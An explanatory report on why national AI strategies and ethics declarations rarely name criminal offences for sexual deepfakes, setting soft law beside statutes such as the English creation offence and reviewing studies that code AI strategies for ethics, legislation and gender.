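# National AI strategies and the criminal law on sexual deepfakes: why general AI policies rarely name offences, and what protects people

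## What AI strategies, ethics principles and criminal offences are

Governments deal with artificial intelligence (AI) in texts of very different legal force. They set goals and express values in strategies and ethics statements, and create legal duties in statutes, some of which allow courts to imprison people. Sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people, can now be made by anyone with free tools and little skill. They come up in both kinds of text, and a victim's options depend a good deal on which kind it is.

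### National AI strategies

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's goals and plans for AI and does not bind private persons. Canada launched one in 2017, and CIFAR, the research institute that led it, calls it the world's first in *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*. It was mostly a plan for funding research. The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* puts the first budget at $125 million, for attracting and training researchers and for three institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The strategy included law as a subject to study. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Canada AI Strategy* lists among the goals "global thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI. A research plan of this kind had no obvious place for a list of crimes.

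China and Finland followed within the year. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 strategies in preparation. They included any document that was strictly about AI and covered an entire country, even if its title was "action plan" or "policy framework". They left out general digital strategies and plans for one sector, such as defence. This matters for deepfakes because a government may well put its promises about online abuse into a digital or online-safety plan, which a count of AI strategies would miss.

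Ministries for technology or industry usually write national AI strategies. Canada's current strategy, AI for All, comes from Evan Solomon, the minister for AI and digital innovation. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced it on 4 June 2026, according to the government's news release, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Solomon's department drew on more than 11,000 public submissions and a task force of 28 experts. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies drafted South Africa's, and neither department is responsible for criminal law.

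Most of *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) concerns skills, jobs, computing power and business; one target is to raise the share of firms that use AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034. A short passage on safety describes deepfakes as "already used as a form of sexual violence" and promises Canadians "the legal tools to combat deepfakes". It names no forbidden act, penalty or prosecutor. Nine of the ten actions listed under protection and safety begin with "Canada will". They are promises about the government's own conduct and require nothing of anyone else. A typical English criminal provision, by contrast, opens with "A person commits an offence if".

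### From soft law to criminal law

Lawyers class AI strategies as soft law. In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, the lawyer Marco Pasqua uses the term for norms, principles and guidelines that are meant to influence behaviour but cannot be enforced directly. Declarations of AI ethics are also soft law. The best known is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains five principles for trustworthy AI, including transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, can also issue Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain. It describes its Recommendations as "not legally binding". They are political commitments, and it expects governments that sign up to do their best to follow them.

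UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, took the same approach. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, asks them to apply it "on a voluntary basis", by "whatever legislative or other measures may be required". Each state therefore decides whether a principle needs a statute.

Soft law does have effects. Pasqua traces the transparency and accountability rules in the European Union's AI Act to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019, and notes that UNESCO's members have to report on what they have done. But a government or company that ignores soft law risks little more than damage to its reputation.

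A draft policy has even less force than an adopted one. South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (UCT Libraries, 2026) reproduces the department's description of it as "a point of departure". The news outlet News24 then found that several of the academic journals in the draft's references did not exist. The minister announced its withdrawal that same month, and *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (Reuters, 2026) reported that an AI system had apparently produced the citations. The formal notice followed in a Government Gazette dated 12 June (ITWeb, 2026). Neither the publication nor the withdrawal changed anyone's legal duties. If the government had adopted the draft, it would have become a strategy, whereas a bill becomes law if parliament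 passes it.

Binding law means a statute, regulation or treaty that creates legal duties, whether or not a breach is a crime. The EU's AI Act, for example, places duties on those who develop and use AI systems, and the duties grow with the risk. Much law of this type relies on administrative penalties, which are fines or orders that a regulator imposes, usually on a company, without a criminal conviction. These penalties can hurt a firm that offers a harmful product, but they usually don't affect the person who used it, such as a victim's former partner.

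For that person there has to be a criminal offence, which is an act that the law defines, with a required state of mind and a penalty, and that the state can prosecute. Pasqua counts criminal liability among the matters that ethical charters cannot settle and that need statutes and case law. The victim can also sue under civil law. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, Judith Bailie (2026) notes that a number of countries have added compensation and orders to remove material from internet platforms.

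### The parts of an offence

A recent example of a criminal offence is creating a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, which has been illegal in England and Wales since 6 February 2026. Parliament introduced the offence in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

The first part is the conduct, meaning what the accused did. Here, that is creating an image that looks like a photograph or film of a person in an intimate state. Parliament limited this definition by excluding edits to a real photograph that add no person and no intimate detail, so somebody who brightens an existing picture has not created a fake one.

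The next element of an offence is the accused's state of mind. The English creation offence requires the creator to act intentionally, but the prosecutor does not have to prove a motive. Some other offences do require one. Under the amended *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, one version of the offence of sharing an intimate image requires an intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, and another requires that the accused shared it for their own or someone else's sexual gratification. A motive requirement makes a case harder to prove, because the accused can say the picture was a joke. Bailie reports that some countries have moved to creation offences that depend only on consent.

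The English offence requires both that the person in the image did not consent and that the maker did not reasonably believe they had. A court judges whether a belief was reasonable from all the circumstances, including any steps the maker took to find out, so a maker who never asked would have difficulty arguing that his belief was reasonable.

An accused person who can prove a "reasonable excuse" for making the image has a defence. Parliament did not define the phrase, and it required ministers to review within two years how the defence works.

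The penalty is a fine, a prison term of less than a year, or both, and a magistrates' court hears the case without a jury. An authority, normally the Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales, has to bring the charge. Unlike in a civil claim, the victim does not have to pay for the case or run it, but depends on police and prosecutors to take it up. The prosecution must also start within three years of the act and within six months of the day when a prosecutor has enough evidence. Because cases depend on these decisions and deadlines, even a fully defined offence can lead to few trials.

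### Sexual deepfakes, and the acts a law can reach

A sexual deepfake is a synthetic or altered sexual or nude image, video or recording of an identifiable real person, made or shared without that person's consent. The word "deepfake" alone covers any picture, video or sound fabricated or manipulated with AI to look authentic, such as a politician's invented speech. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, cites a 2023 report in which pornography made up 98 per cent of deepfake videos online, and 99 per cent depicted women. These figures are three years old and cover only videos posted online, so they leave out the still images that people make on a phone and never post.

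Many still images come from nudification tools, which are apps, sites or model features that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image. Bailie links these apps to a significant rise in sexual deepfakes of women and girls. Such a tool can also be part of a general product. In December 2025 a British journalist found sexualised images of herself on X, made with the platform's own AI tool, Grok. According to UN Women, X took days to restrict the function.

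Sexual deepfakes are a form of image-based sexual abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images without consent, whether the images are real or synthetic. Some of the law on deepfakes covers this whole category. The English sharing offence, for example, includes pictures that only appear to show someone in an intimate state, so it covers deepfakes without mentioning AI. The offence has been in force since 31 January 2024, according to the College of Policing's *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state*.

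One episode can involve several acts. Suppose an office worker sends a colleague's holiday photograph to a stranger in an online group and asks for a nude version. The stranger makes it with a nudification app and sends it back. The office worker keeps the picture, threatens the colleague with it, and then posts it. Legislators can make all of these acts crimes, or only some.

- Sharing is the act that countries most often cover. Bailie finds a range of jurisdictions that punish it, and a smaller but growing number that punish creating or requesting.
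- Threatening to share can frighten or coerce a victim even if nobody else ever sees the image.
- A creation offence is a crime that a person commits by making a sexual deepfake, even without sharing it. It reaches the stranger at the moment the app finishes.
- An offence of requesting catches the office worker at the start. The English version applies whether or not anyone makes the image, and wherever in the world the stranger lives.
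- Possessing goes further still, since it can reach people who neither ordered nor made the picture. South Korea punishes possession and even viewing.
- Supplying the tool moves the law from the user to the maker of the app. In England and Wales this has been a crime since 29 June 2026, under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and managers who consent to the offence are liable along with their company.

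The last item slightly blurs the line between criminal law and regulation, because a company can be prosecuted in a criminal court as well as fined by a regulator. Unlike a regulator's fine, a prosecution can lead to a conviction, and an individual manager may face a prison sentence.

Sexual images of children usually come under separate laws, which are older and stricter. England's main statute on indecent photographs of children dates from 1978, and Parliament extended it to realistic fakes in 1994. The adult offences depend on a lack of consent, but consent makes no difference where the image shows the sexual abuse of a child. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the court decides by an objective test whether an image is indecent, so the accused's own opinion does not count. The newest provisions are also stricter about images of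 children. Parliament has made it a crime to make or supply a generator for adult images, and for child abuse images it has also legislated against possessing one. The section on possession, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was not yet in force when the official site last revised its text. The harder legal choices of recent years, about motive, consent and private creation, therefore mainly concern adults.

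It is hard to say how many countries have such offences, and surveys of them can go out of date within weeks. UN Women wrote in a February 2026 explainer that fewer than half of countries had laws against online abuse, and that even fewer had laws specifically on AI-generated deepfakes. It also criticised British law for not covering the creation of deepfakes, although the English creation offence had come into force twenty days earlier.

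The remaining questions are why governments that write at length about AI, and sometimes call deepfakes a form of violence, so rarely name an offence in their general AI policies, and whether people are less safe as a result. A country's criminal code may cover deepfakes well even if its AI strategy never mentions them. Another country may express concern about deepfakes throughout its strategy but have no offence to charge. Even where the offence exists, a victim still needs police who can trace the maker and a platform that takes the image down.

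## Legal theory: why a strategy does not create crimes

A government cannot make an act criminal by condemning it in a policy document, however strongly. This follows from basic principles of criminal law and explains why AI strategies contain no offences of their own. Why so few strategies promise to create offences is a separate question, with several competing explanations.

### How hard a rule is

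Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international relations, judge how "hard" a rule is by three measures. Obligation is how strongly the rule binds those it addresses. Precision is how clearly it sets out what they must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much authority a third party, such as a court, has to interpret the rule and settle disputes about it. A rule can be high on one measure and low on another. Abbott and Snidal designed the scheme for agreements between states, but it works for domestic texts too.

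Canada's numerical target for the share of firms that use AI, for example, is precise, but it binds nobody and no court can rule on it. The strategy's promise of legal tools against deepfakes rates low on precision, binding force and the role of courts. The English offence of creating a fake intimate image rates high on all three, because Parliament defined the act, the law binds everyone in England and Wales, and magistrates decide the cases.

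A rule can also be legally binding without being criminal. For example, a company that breaches the EU's AI Act normally faces an administrative fine. So the three measures distinguish a strategy from binding law, but meeting them is not enough to make a rule criminal.

Abbott and Snidal argue that governments often choose soft rules on purpose, because they are easier to agree on, limit a state's independence less, and leave room for adjustment when outcomes are uncertain. In criminal law that flexibility is a defect, because the accused has a right to know the rule in advance.

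### No punishment without law

Under the legality principle, a court may punish a person only for an act that the law had clearly made criminal beforehand. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting a person of anything that was not an offence under national or international law when they did it, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time. Governments may not suspend Article 7 even in wartime, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024).

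The University of Nottingham's *Nullum crimen sine lege*, a collection of such provisions, includes some that are more detailed. The Greek constitution requires a law to define "the constitutive elements of the act" before anyone commits it. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires judges to read the definition of a crime strictly and not to extend it by analogy.

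In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights considered how clearly a law must define an offence. Greek courts had convicted Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, of proselytism, or trying to convert people, after he called on a woman in Crete in 1986 and talked to her about religion. The statute covered "any direct or indirect attempt to intrude on the religious beliefs" of someone of another faith, with the aim of undermining them, by means such as inducements, fraud or taking advantage of the person's naivety. Kokkinakis argued that this definition was too vague for a criminal offence.

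The Court agreed that the law must define an offence clearly. But it considered a definition clear enough if a person can tell from the wording, with the help of earlier judgments if need be, which acts would make them liable. By eight votes to one it held that the Greek statute met this test, though Kokkinakis won his case on the ground of freedom of religion. Judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti accepted that the law was foreseeable but complained that its "haziness" left the courts too much discretion.

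This test, which lawyers call foreseeability, is therefore not very demanding. In a later French case, a supermarket manager had unlawfully sold medicinal products, whose legal definition had grey areas. The European Court of Human Rights held that with proper legal advice the manager should have seen the risk of prosecution. But the court has rejected overly vague concepts, as in a 2009 case against Estonia.

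Article 7 does not require a statute either, and the Court accepts offences that judges developed over the centuries, as in English common law. Individual countries can be stricter, as England now is. According to the case summary *Regina v Knuller (Publishing, Printing and Promotions) Ltd*, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held in 1972 that only an Act of Parliament could create a new offence.

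The same court returned to the point in 2005, after prosecutors had charged two men with public nuisance, an old common-law crime. One had mailed racially offensive material to individuals. The other had sent a friend some salt in an envelope as a joke, but it leaked and caused a terrorism scare. According to the summary *Common Law – Public Nuisance – Extent*, the judges held that the crime required an effect on the public, which neither man had intended. They also doubted earlier cases in which courts had used public nuisance against men who made obscene telephone calls, including one in which 494 women in Norfolk had reported 605 calls. Baroness Hale explained that separate injuries to individuals do not add up to a common injury. Someone who makes fake nude pictures of dozens of classmates also injures them one by one, so a prosecutor would have met the same obstacle. Parliament has since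 replaced the common-law crime with a statutory one, as the UK Supreme Court noted in *R (Respondent) v McCafferty and others (Appellants)* (2026).

### Charging a person under an ethical principle

Take the sentence "AI must respect human dignity", which is typical of declarations of AI ethics. Suppose that police have traced the stranger who used a nudification app on the photograph of an office worker's colleague, and that a prosecutor wants to bring a charge under this sentence. The prosecutor lacks nearly everything:

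- There is no law in force. A court applying Article 7 has to find a legal provision that made the act punishable on the day it happened, and a policy document is not one.
- Nobody is under a duty. The subject of the sentence is AI, which cannot stand trial, and it is unclear whether the drafters had developers, operators or users in mind.
- The sentence names no act. Making the picture, sending it and keeping it may all be disrespectful, but so is a crude cartoon that nobody wants to prosecute.
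- Consent does not come into it, so the court could not tell an abusive picture from one that the colleague had agreed to.
- It requires no state of mind. Article 7 calls for a mental link between the offender and the act, and the prosecutor would not know whether to prove intention, recklessness or mere carelessness.
- No penalty applies. A sentence may not exceed the limits that the law sets, and here there are none.
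- No authority has the power to bring the case, and no court has the power to hear it.

Parliament could fix some of this by making it a crime to breach the national AI principles. The European Court of Human Rights considered this technique in a 2020 advisory opinion and accepted that one provision may define a crime by referring to another, even a more abstract one. However, the two provisions read together must allow a person to foresee what conduct would make them liable, and the provision referred to may not widen the crime. A clause that merely referred to human dignity would provide a penalty and a court but would not define the prohibited act. Even the vague Greek law on proselytism specified an attempt, an aim and a list of means.

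The prosecutor might look for an older offence instead. Judges may interpret an offence but not extend it by analogy, and the difference can be slight. Fedorczyk (2025), in *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, compares two countries where this mattered. In 2023 an Amsterdam court applied a Dutch article on making sexual images of a person without consent to a deepfake for the first time, and sentenced the maker to 180 hours of community service. Italy's older offence concerned explicit images that were leaked after the people in them had helped to make them or agreed to their making. Read literally, it did not cover deepfakes. The Dutch judges had some room to interpret their law because the legislature had already defined a prohibited act and set a maximum sentence.

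### Competing explanations for the silence

Strategies contain no crimes because, under the legality principle, only legislation, or in some countries case law, can create them. The principle does not explain why strategies rarely name offences that the government plans to introduce. Ministers often announce bills in policy papers, and Article 7 does not prevent a strategy from promising that the government will make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake.

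A second possible reason is that crime is outside the strategies' scope. Many strategies exist to attract investment and train people, and Canada's first was essentially a research budget. The law professor Gary Marchant adds in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that competing governments are reluctant to hold back a new industry. Many members of the European Parliament had hoped for new rules in the European Commission's AI strategy of April 2018, but the Commission proposed none and promised guidelines by the end of the year. If so, a strategy about growth would omit AI-assisted fraud or blackmail just as readily as sexual deepfakes.

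Criminal law also tends to be the responsibility of a justice ministry, not the department that writes the AI strategy. In the EU, responsibility is divided further because member states write most criminal law. When the EU does act, it requires them to legislate, as Directive (EU) 2024/1385 did for some sexual deepfakes. If this division explains why AI strategies rarely name offences, commitments to create them should appear in justice bills or plans on violence against women. Fedorczyk agrees that criminal law and technology regulation are developed separately but regards that as a failure of coordination. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, were both broad enough to address sexual deepfakes but barely did so as first adopted.

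Legislators may have good reasons not to mention AI in criminal offences. The Dutch article punishes anyone who intentionally and unlawfully makes "a visual representation of a sexual nature of another person", whatever the tool. In October 2025, Italy instead made it a crime to spread content falsified with AI. The Italian offence applies only if the content could mislead people about its authenticity and causes "unjust harm". Fedorczyk objects that an obvious fake can humiliate its victim too. The offence also would not cover a picture faked by hand. A government that already has a good technology-neutral offence has little to announce about sexual deepfakes in an AI strategy.

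The pacing problem arises when a technology develops and affects people faster than legislators can respond. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (Carnegie Council, 2021) gives the example of nanotechnology. Fifteen years earlier, some experts had insisted that only hard law could govern it, but the United States still had no law specific to the field. Marchant also cites testimony in a 2018 House of Lords report on AI that overly specific legislation can be almost out of date by the time it is enacted.

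This argument is rather weak for sexual deepfakes. The tools have improved greatly since a Reddit user brought them to public notice in 2017, but the wrong is the same. Legislators had also addressed it much earlier for images of children. England covered realistic fakes in 1994, and a 2011 EU directive covers "realistic images" of a child. Marchant is also writing mainly about comprehensive regulation of AI across many industries and agencies, and accepts that governments should pursue traditional regulation in the "slivers" of the field that suit it. An offence of making fake sexual images would cover only a very narrow part of that field.

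Vague wording is also politically useful. Governments and companies that disagree about whether to punish someone for making a sexual deepfake without sharing it can all sign a sentence about dignity. Marchant thinks some vagueness is unavoidable when a text has to cover so many uses of AI, but also warns of "whitewashing", in which soft law gives the impression that a problem is being dealt with. Critics of AI policy usually call this ethics washing, the use of ethical language to look responsible and avoid binding rules. *Soft law 2.0*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site about the research project that Marchant worked on, gives the precedent of video-game publishers, who set up their own age ratings to avoid government interference.

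Ethics washing better explains why AI strategies lack duties on companies than why they lack offences for users. An AI firm has a strong reason to resist liability for what its image generator produces, but it loses little if the police prosecute a customer. If industry influence were the main cause, countries would probably punish users well before they punished the suppliers of the tools.

Fedorczyk offers the harsher explanation that legislators and regulators overlooked a harm that falls mainly on women. The AI Act as first adopted put deepfakes in its "limited risk" category and required only that people who make them disclose that the content is artificial, which does little for the woman depicted. The main text of the Digital Services Act does not mention sexual deepfakes. The nearest reference is in a recital, which only guides interpretation, and it treats the material as a kind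 of illegal pornography. Fedorczyk sees this as putting innovation before the dignity of adult victims.

This analysis of legal texts can establish the gap more firmly than the motive behind it. Its best evidence is the contrast between images of children and images of adults, because the legality principle, the pacing problem and the division between ministries apply equally to both. But images of adults raise questions about consent and private use that images of children do not. Fedorczyk reports that criminal lawyers still disagree about whether to punish creation alone and whether to require harm or a specific intent. That dispute, rather than neglect, may explain some of the delay.

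Several of these explanations could be true together, but they lead to different expectations about what strategies and penal codes contain.

| Explanation | Expected in strategies | Expected in penal codes |
|---|---|---|
| Only legislation creates crimes | No offences, but quite possibly promises of offences | No particular pattern |
| Strategies promote investment and skills | Silence about AI-assisted crime of every kind | Offences appear regardless of what the strategy covers |
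| Criminal law belongs to another ministry or to EU member states | Silence, or a pointer to another plan | Justice ministries bring the bills; in the EU, national codes change after a directive |
| Offences are better without a named technology | Silence, because existing law is enough | Offences cover deepfakes without mentioning AI |
| Technology outruns legislation | Early strategies are silent and later ones are more specific | Offences lag behind the tools, for child and adult victims alike |
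| Vague wording wins agreement and shields industry | Plenty of ethical language and few duties on companies | Offences for users come long before offences for suppliers |
| Legislators overlooked the harm to women | Deepfakes feature as a threat to elections or children | Offences protecting adults come late and carry extra conditions |

A strategy may omit deepfakes for almost any of these reasons, so counting the strategies that mention them cannot settle the question. Criminal codes are more informative. If a country's strategy omits deepfakes but its code contains a broad, technology-neutral offence, that is evidence against neglect. Neglect is more plausible if the code protects children but not adults.

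### Whether soft law leads to statutes or delays them

Some lawyers are fairly relaxed about strategies that name no offences because they see soft law as a first stage. In *Soft Law 2.0*, Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) present soft law as an "agile and effective" way to govern AI. They argue that it is fast because an organisation can adopt or revise a code without going through a legislature. It can also try several versions at once and apply them across borders. Others can then enforce the code indirectly, as leading journals do by accepting stem-cell papers only from researchers who show that they followed the agreed standards.

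Soft law can also gain legal force. Marchant writes in the Carnegie Council article that once an industry has settled on a set of principles, courts may hold a company liable for damage it caused by ignoring them. The House of Lords report of 2018 recommended a voluntary AI code that could later become the basis for a statute. Marchant and Gutierrez do not claim that this happens automatically. About two-thirds of the 634 soft-law programmes they collected had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were kept, and they want every programme to include incentives and checks from the start. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclose that the Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favours limited government, funded a soft-law project at their university.

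The objection is that a voluntary code can replace the statute it was meant to prepare. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, list "antagonists" among the possible relations between hard and soft law. Marchant's own examples give the objection some support. According to the Carnegie Council article, carmakers have a reason to follow private standards for self-driving vehicles because they want to keep the government from moving on to formal regulation.

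Two American cases show that voluntary guidance can become binding, but does not always do so. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, begins with the cybersecurity framework that the US standards agency NIST issued as voluntary guidance in 2014. Two years later, officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around it. In 2017 the president ordered agencies to apply it, and those that applied it poorly put their IT budgets at risk. Government contractors had to apply it too. Ohio, Utah and other states then gave companies whose security programmes met this standard a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

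The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, by contrast, never became law. President Obama's administration published it in 2012 as a voluntary code with seven rights and said it would work with Congress to put them into law. A draft bill followed in 2015, but industry said it would slow innovation, consumer groups found it full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The government could press its own agencies and contractors through budgets and purchasing, but it lacked that leverage over Facebook because it was not a customer. Liu supports soft law as a beginning but warns that soft law alone could lead to a decade of voluntary commitments with no enforceable accountability.

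Marchant answers the charge of delay by arguing that the choice is often between soft law and nothing. This is a fair point about nanotechnology, where no statute was coming. It may also be fair about privacy, since a bill with opponents on both sides could well have failed even without an earlier voluntary code. To show that soft law delayed a statute, a critic would need a case where legislators were ready to act but held back because a code existed.

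For sexual deepfakes, the larger difficulty is that all these means of pressure work on organisations. Insurers, journals, grant-makers and government buyers can influence a company or a laboratory, but they have no leverage over a person with a nudification app and a colleague's holiday photograph. The successful framework became an audit standard, a condition of government business and a defence in civil suits, but not a criminal offence. Ethical principles could still help create an offence by persuading legislators that one is needed, in which case the bill's history should contain some evidence of their influence.

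## Document studies: what AI strategies and declarations say about sexual deepfakes

Several researchers have reviewed large numbers of AI strategies and ethics statements, and their counts help test the competing explanations for why these texts so rarely name offences. Nearly every national strategy contains ethical language, but far fewer focus on legislation. These documents hardly mention sexual deepfakes, even in countries whose AI policies discuss gender.

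### Soft law before 2020

The 634 soft-law programmes that Gutierrez and Marchant collected date from 2001 to 2019, about 90 per cent of them from the last three of those years. The two researchers report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that public bodies created 36 per cent of the programmes, and alliances of governments, companies and non-profit groups another 21 per cent.

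Gutierrez and Marchant labelled the text of the programmes using 15 themes and 78 narrower topics. The most common themes were education and the loss of jobs, transparency, and ethics. The most common narrower topics were general references to transparency, discrimination and bias, and AI literacy. These mostly concern how organisations build and use AI and how well people understand it. Harm that one person might do to another with an AI tool was not among the leading topics, although sexual deepfakes had been public knowledge since 2017.

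About 30 per cent of the programmes publicly mentioned some means of enforcing or implementing them. Even this figure overstates the protection for victims, because it includes committees, indicators and internal procedures. A company's ethics committee, for example, may be able to stop a product, but it can't punish a customer who misuses one.

### What 74 national strategies contain

Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies, along with regional ones from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic and Baltic countries. They first read the documents to find recurring goals, approaches and principles, and made a codebook from these. On a second reading they copied the passages that matched each code into a spreadsheet, then scored every code as present or absent.

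| Element | Strategies that contain it (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 80% |
| Respect for human dignity | Fewer than 35 | Under half |
| Focus on legislation and regulation | Fewer than 30 | About 40% at most |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
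| National security and law and order as a goal | 15 | 20% |

These figures fit the explanation that strategies omit crime because they exist to promote investment and skills. The codebook's closest goal to crime is national security and law and order, and four in five strategies lack it. Even in the 15 that include it, the goal may refer to something else, such as better software for the police. If most governments left crime out of their AI strategies altogether, the absence of sexual deepfakes does not by itself suggest that they overlooked women in particular.

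The low figure for human dignity is a little surprising, because international declarations on AI ethics regularly mention dignity. A prosecutor who wanted to cite a sentence about dignity would often not find one in the national AI strategy. The figure for human rights covers only the strategies that make human rights a goal, and the codebook has a separate entry for those that list rights among their principles.

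Faveri and Bhasin see a gap between the strategies' ethical language and the commitments needed to put it into practice, and they warn of ethics washing. The scores are consistent with that, since 68 strategies have ethical principles and fewer than 30 focus on legislation. But a research plan with a sincere paragraph on ethics would score the same way. Telling the two apart would require evidence of what the drafters wanted, such as an early draft containing firmer duties that a ministry or company later removed.

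The codebook has no entry for criminal offences, penalties or deepfakes. Faveri and Bhasin derived their codes from the strategies themselves, so they would probably have created such an entry if many strategies named offences. This is only weak evidence, however, because they might well have filed an isolated promise to criminalise deepfakes under "Develop Legislation or Regulation", where it would look the same as a promise to update data protection law. The scoring also gives a single sentence the same weight as a whole chapter.

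The sample also has weaknesses. Faveri and Bhasin counted an updated strategy as a separate document, so the 74 strategies come from fewer than 74 countries. Almost half, 35, had appeared by the end of 2020, and only 23 date from 2023 or later. With so few recent texts and no coding category for deepfakes, the study cannot test the explanation based on the pace of technology. Faveri and Bhasin caution against reading much into year-to-year changes, since some years had only a handful of strategies.

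The researchers also left out strategies that were not in English. They put the number at 11, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as being in another language, including those of Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay. They could not obtain the strategies of another ten countries. The study is therefore a better guide to Europe and the English-speaking world than to Latin America.

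### Countries that discuss gender and AI

In *Bridging the gap*, Schnidrig (2026) looked for deepfakes directly, comparing AI policy documents from 24 countries and a set of international texts against nine themes. These included "technology-facilitated gender-based violence", synthetic media, online harassment and disinformation. The Association for Progressive Communications, which campaigns on digital rights and published the study, has its own definition of the first term: gender-based violence that someone commits or aggravates using phones, the internet or other communication technology. Sexual deepfakes are one form of it. Experts from civil society, universities and policy work later reviewed the findings in a workshop.

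Sixteen of the 24 countries refer to non-discrimination, generally in abstract terms. Deepfakes and other forms of gender-based violence are "almost entirely missing". The main exceptions are the Netherlands and the United States, whose documents mention targeted harassment. When governments write about gender, they mostly discuss women's access to technology, the shortage of women in AI jobs, and biased data.

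Chile has one of the few AI policies with an explicit plan on gender. The plan aims to bring more women into science and AI, correct biased datasets, promote fair audits of AI systems and prevent discrimination in automated decisions. None of these aims would help a woman whose classmate has made a fake nude picture of her. Ireland's strategy concentrates on attracting women to careers in AI. Germany and Brazil recognise bias in AI but do not mention gender-based violence.

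Schnidrig took all 24 countries from the gender section of the Global Index on Responsible AI, so each had at least one official AI document referring to gender equality. If even these countries' AI policies rarely mention deepfakes, other countries' policies are unlikely to mention them often. A random sample would probably have produced an even lower count.

But the sample is mixed, and in some cases the omission means little. For Germany, Schnidrig cites the foreign ministry's guidelines on feminist foreign policy. Canada's document is a 2019 directive on how federal departments automate decisions, and Singapore's is a 2020 model framework for organisations that use AI. The drafters of these three documents had no obvious reason to discuss what private individuals do with photographs. The study also stops in December 2025, and Schnidrig had to rely on machine translation for some texts.

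Still, it fills some of the gaps that Faveri and Bhasin left. It covers seven countries whose strategies they list as inaccessible or not in English: Bulgaria, Chile, Croatia, the Dominican Republic, Greece, Senegal and Slovenia. For Senegal, Schnidrig had only a public summary of the strategy and a UNESCO assessment.

Schnidrig recorded the legal force of each document but did not code for named offences either. The index had classed many national strategies as "binding" because governments had formally adopted them. Schnidrig counted a text as enforceable only if it created legal obligations, compliance requirements or sanctions. By that standard, 15 countries had policies without legal force, seven had voluntary guidance, and only Canada and Greece had an enforceable framework. The Canadian directive applies within the federal administration. It requires officials to analyse how an automated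 system affects people of different genders, but places no duty on someone who uses a nudification app at home.

### Six texts in detail

The study also covers international texts, which differ more from one another than the national ones do. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation has unusually wide reach because its definition of "AI actors" includes end-users as well as programmers and companies, and all of them "should" respect its values and principles. By its wording, it applies to the stranger who turned the colleague's holiday photograph into a nude. A minister could also cite it in support of a creation offence.

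The Recommendation gives that minister little help in deciding what the offence should cover. Schnidrig found that it calls for ethical impact assessments to include gender equality, for dedicated public budgets, and for redress when AI causes discrimination or harm. It does not explicitly mention technology-facilitated gender-based violence.

The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), which the union's Executive Council adopted in Accra that July, is mainly a development plan. The OECD's database entry for it, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), lists measures to build skills, attract investment and reduce risks between 2025 and 2030. According to Schnidrig, the strategy identifies deepfakes and disinformation as risks and encourages safeguards for vulnerable groups, but does not connect deepfakes with gender. This is roughly what one would expect if policymakers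 had noticed deepfakes but overlooked the people they mostly harm.

The omission may have had wider effects in Africa than it would have elsewhere. Faveri and Bhasin found that national strategies follow the regional one more closely in the African Union than in the EU or the Nordic and Baltic region. They suggest that governments with little capacity for AI policy borrow from the continental text. If so, including a paragraph on sexual deepfakes in that text could have led several countries to adopt one, although some African governments had published their strategies before the text existed.

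Governments at the United Nations agreed a Global Digital Compact in 2024, a broad statement on digital policy. It commits them to countering technology-facilitated gender-based violence and also has provisions on AI, but Schnidrig points out that these are in separate sections and not linked. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments, linked the two in a joint statement in 2025. It listed online harassment and the non-consensual sharing or making of intimate images among the human rights risks that AI enables, and called for safeguards throughout the development and use of AI systems.

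Canada's strategy of June 2026 is even more direct, because it promises legal tools. These examples might suggest that AI policy texts become more specific as the problem grows.

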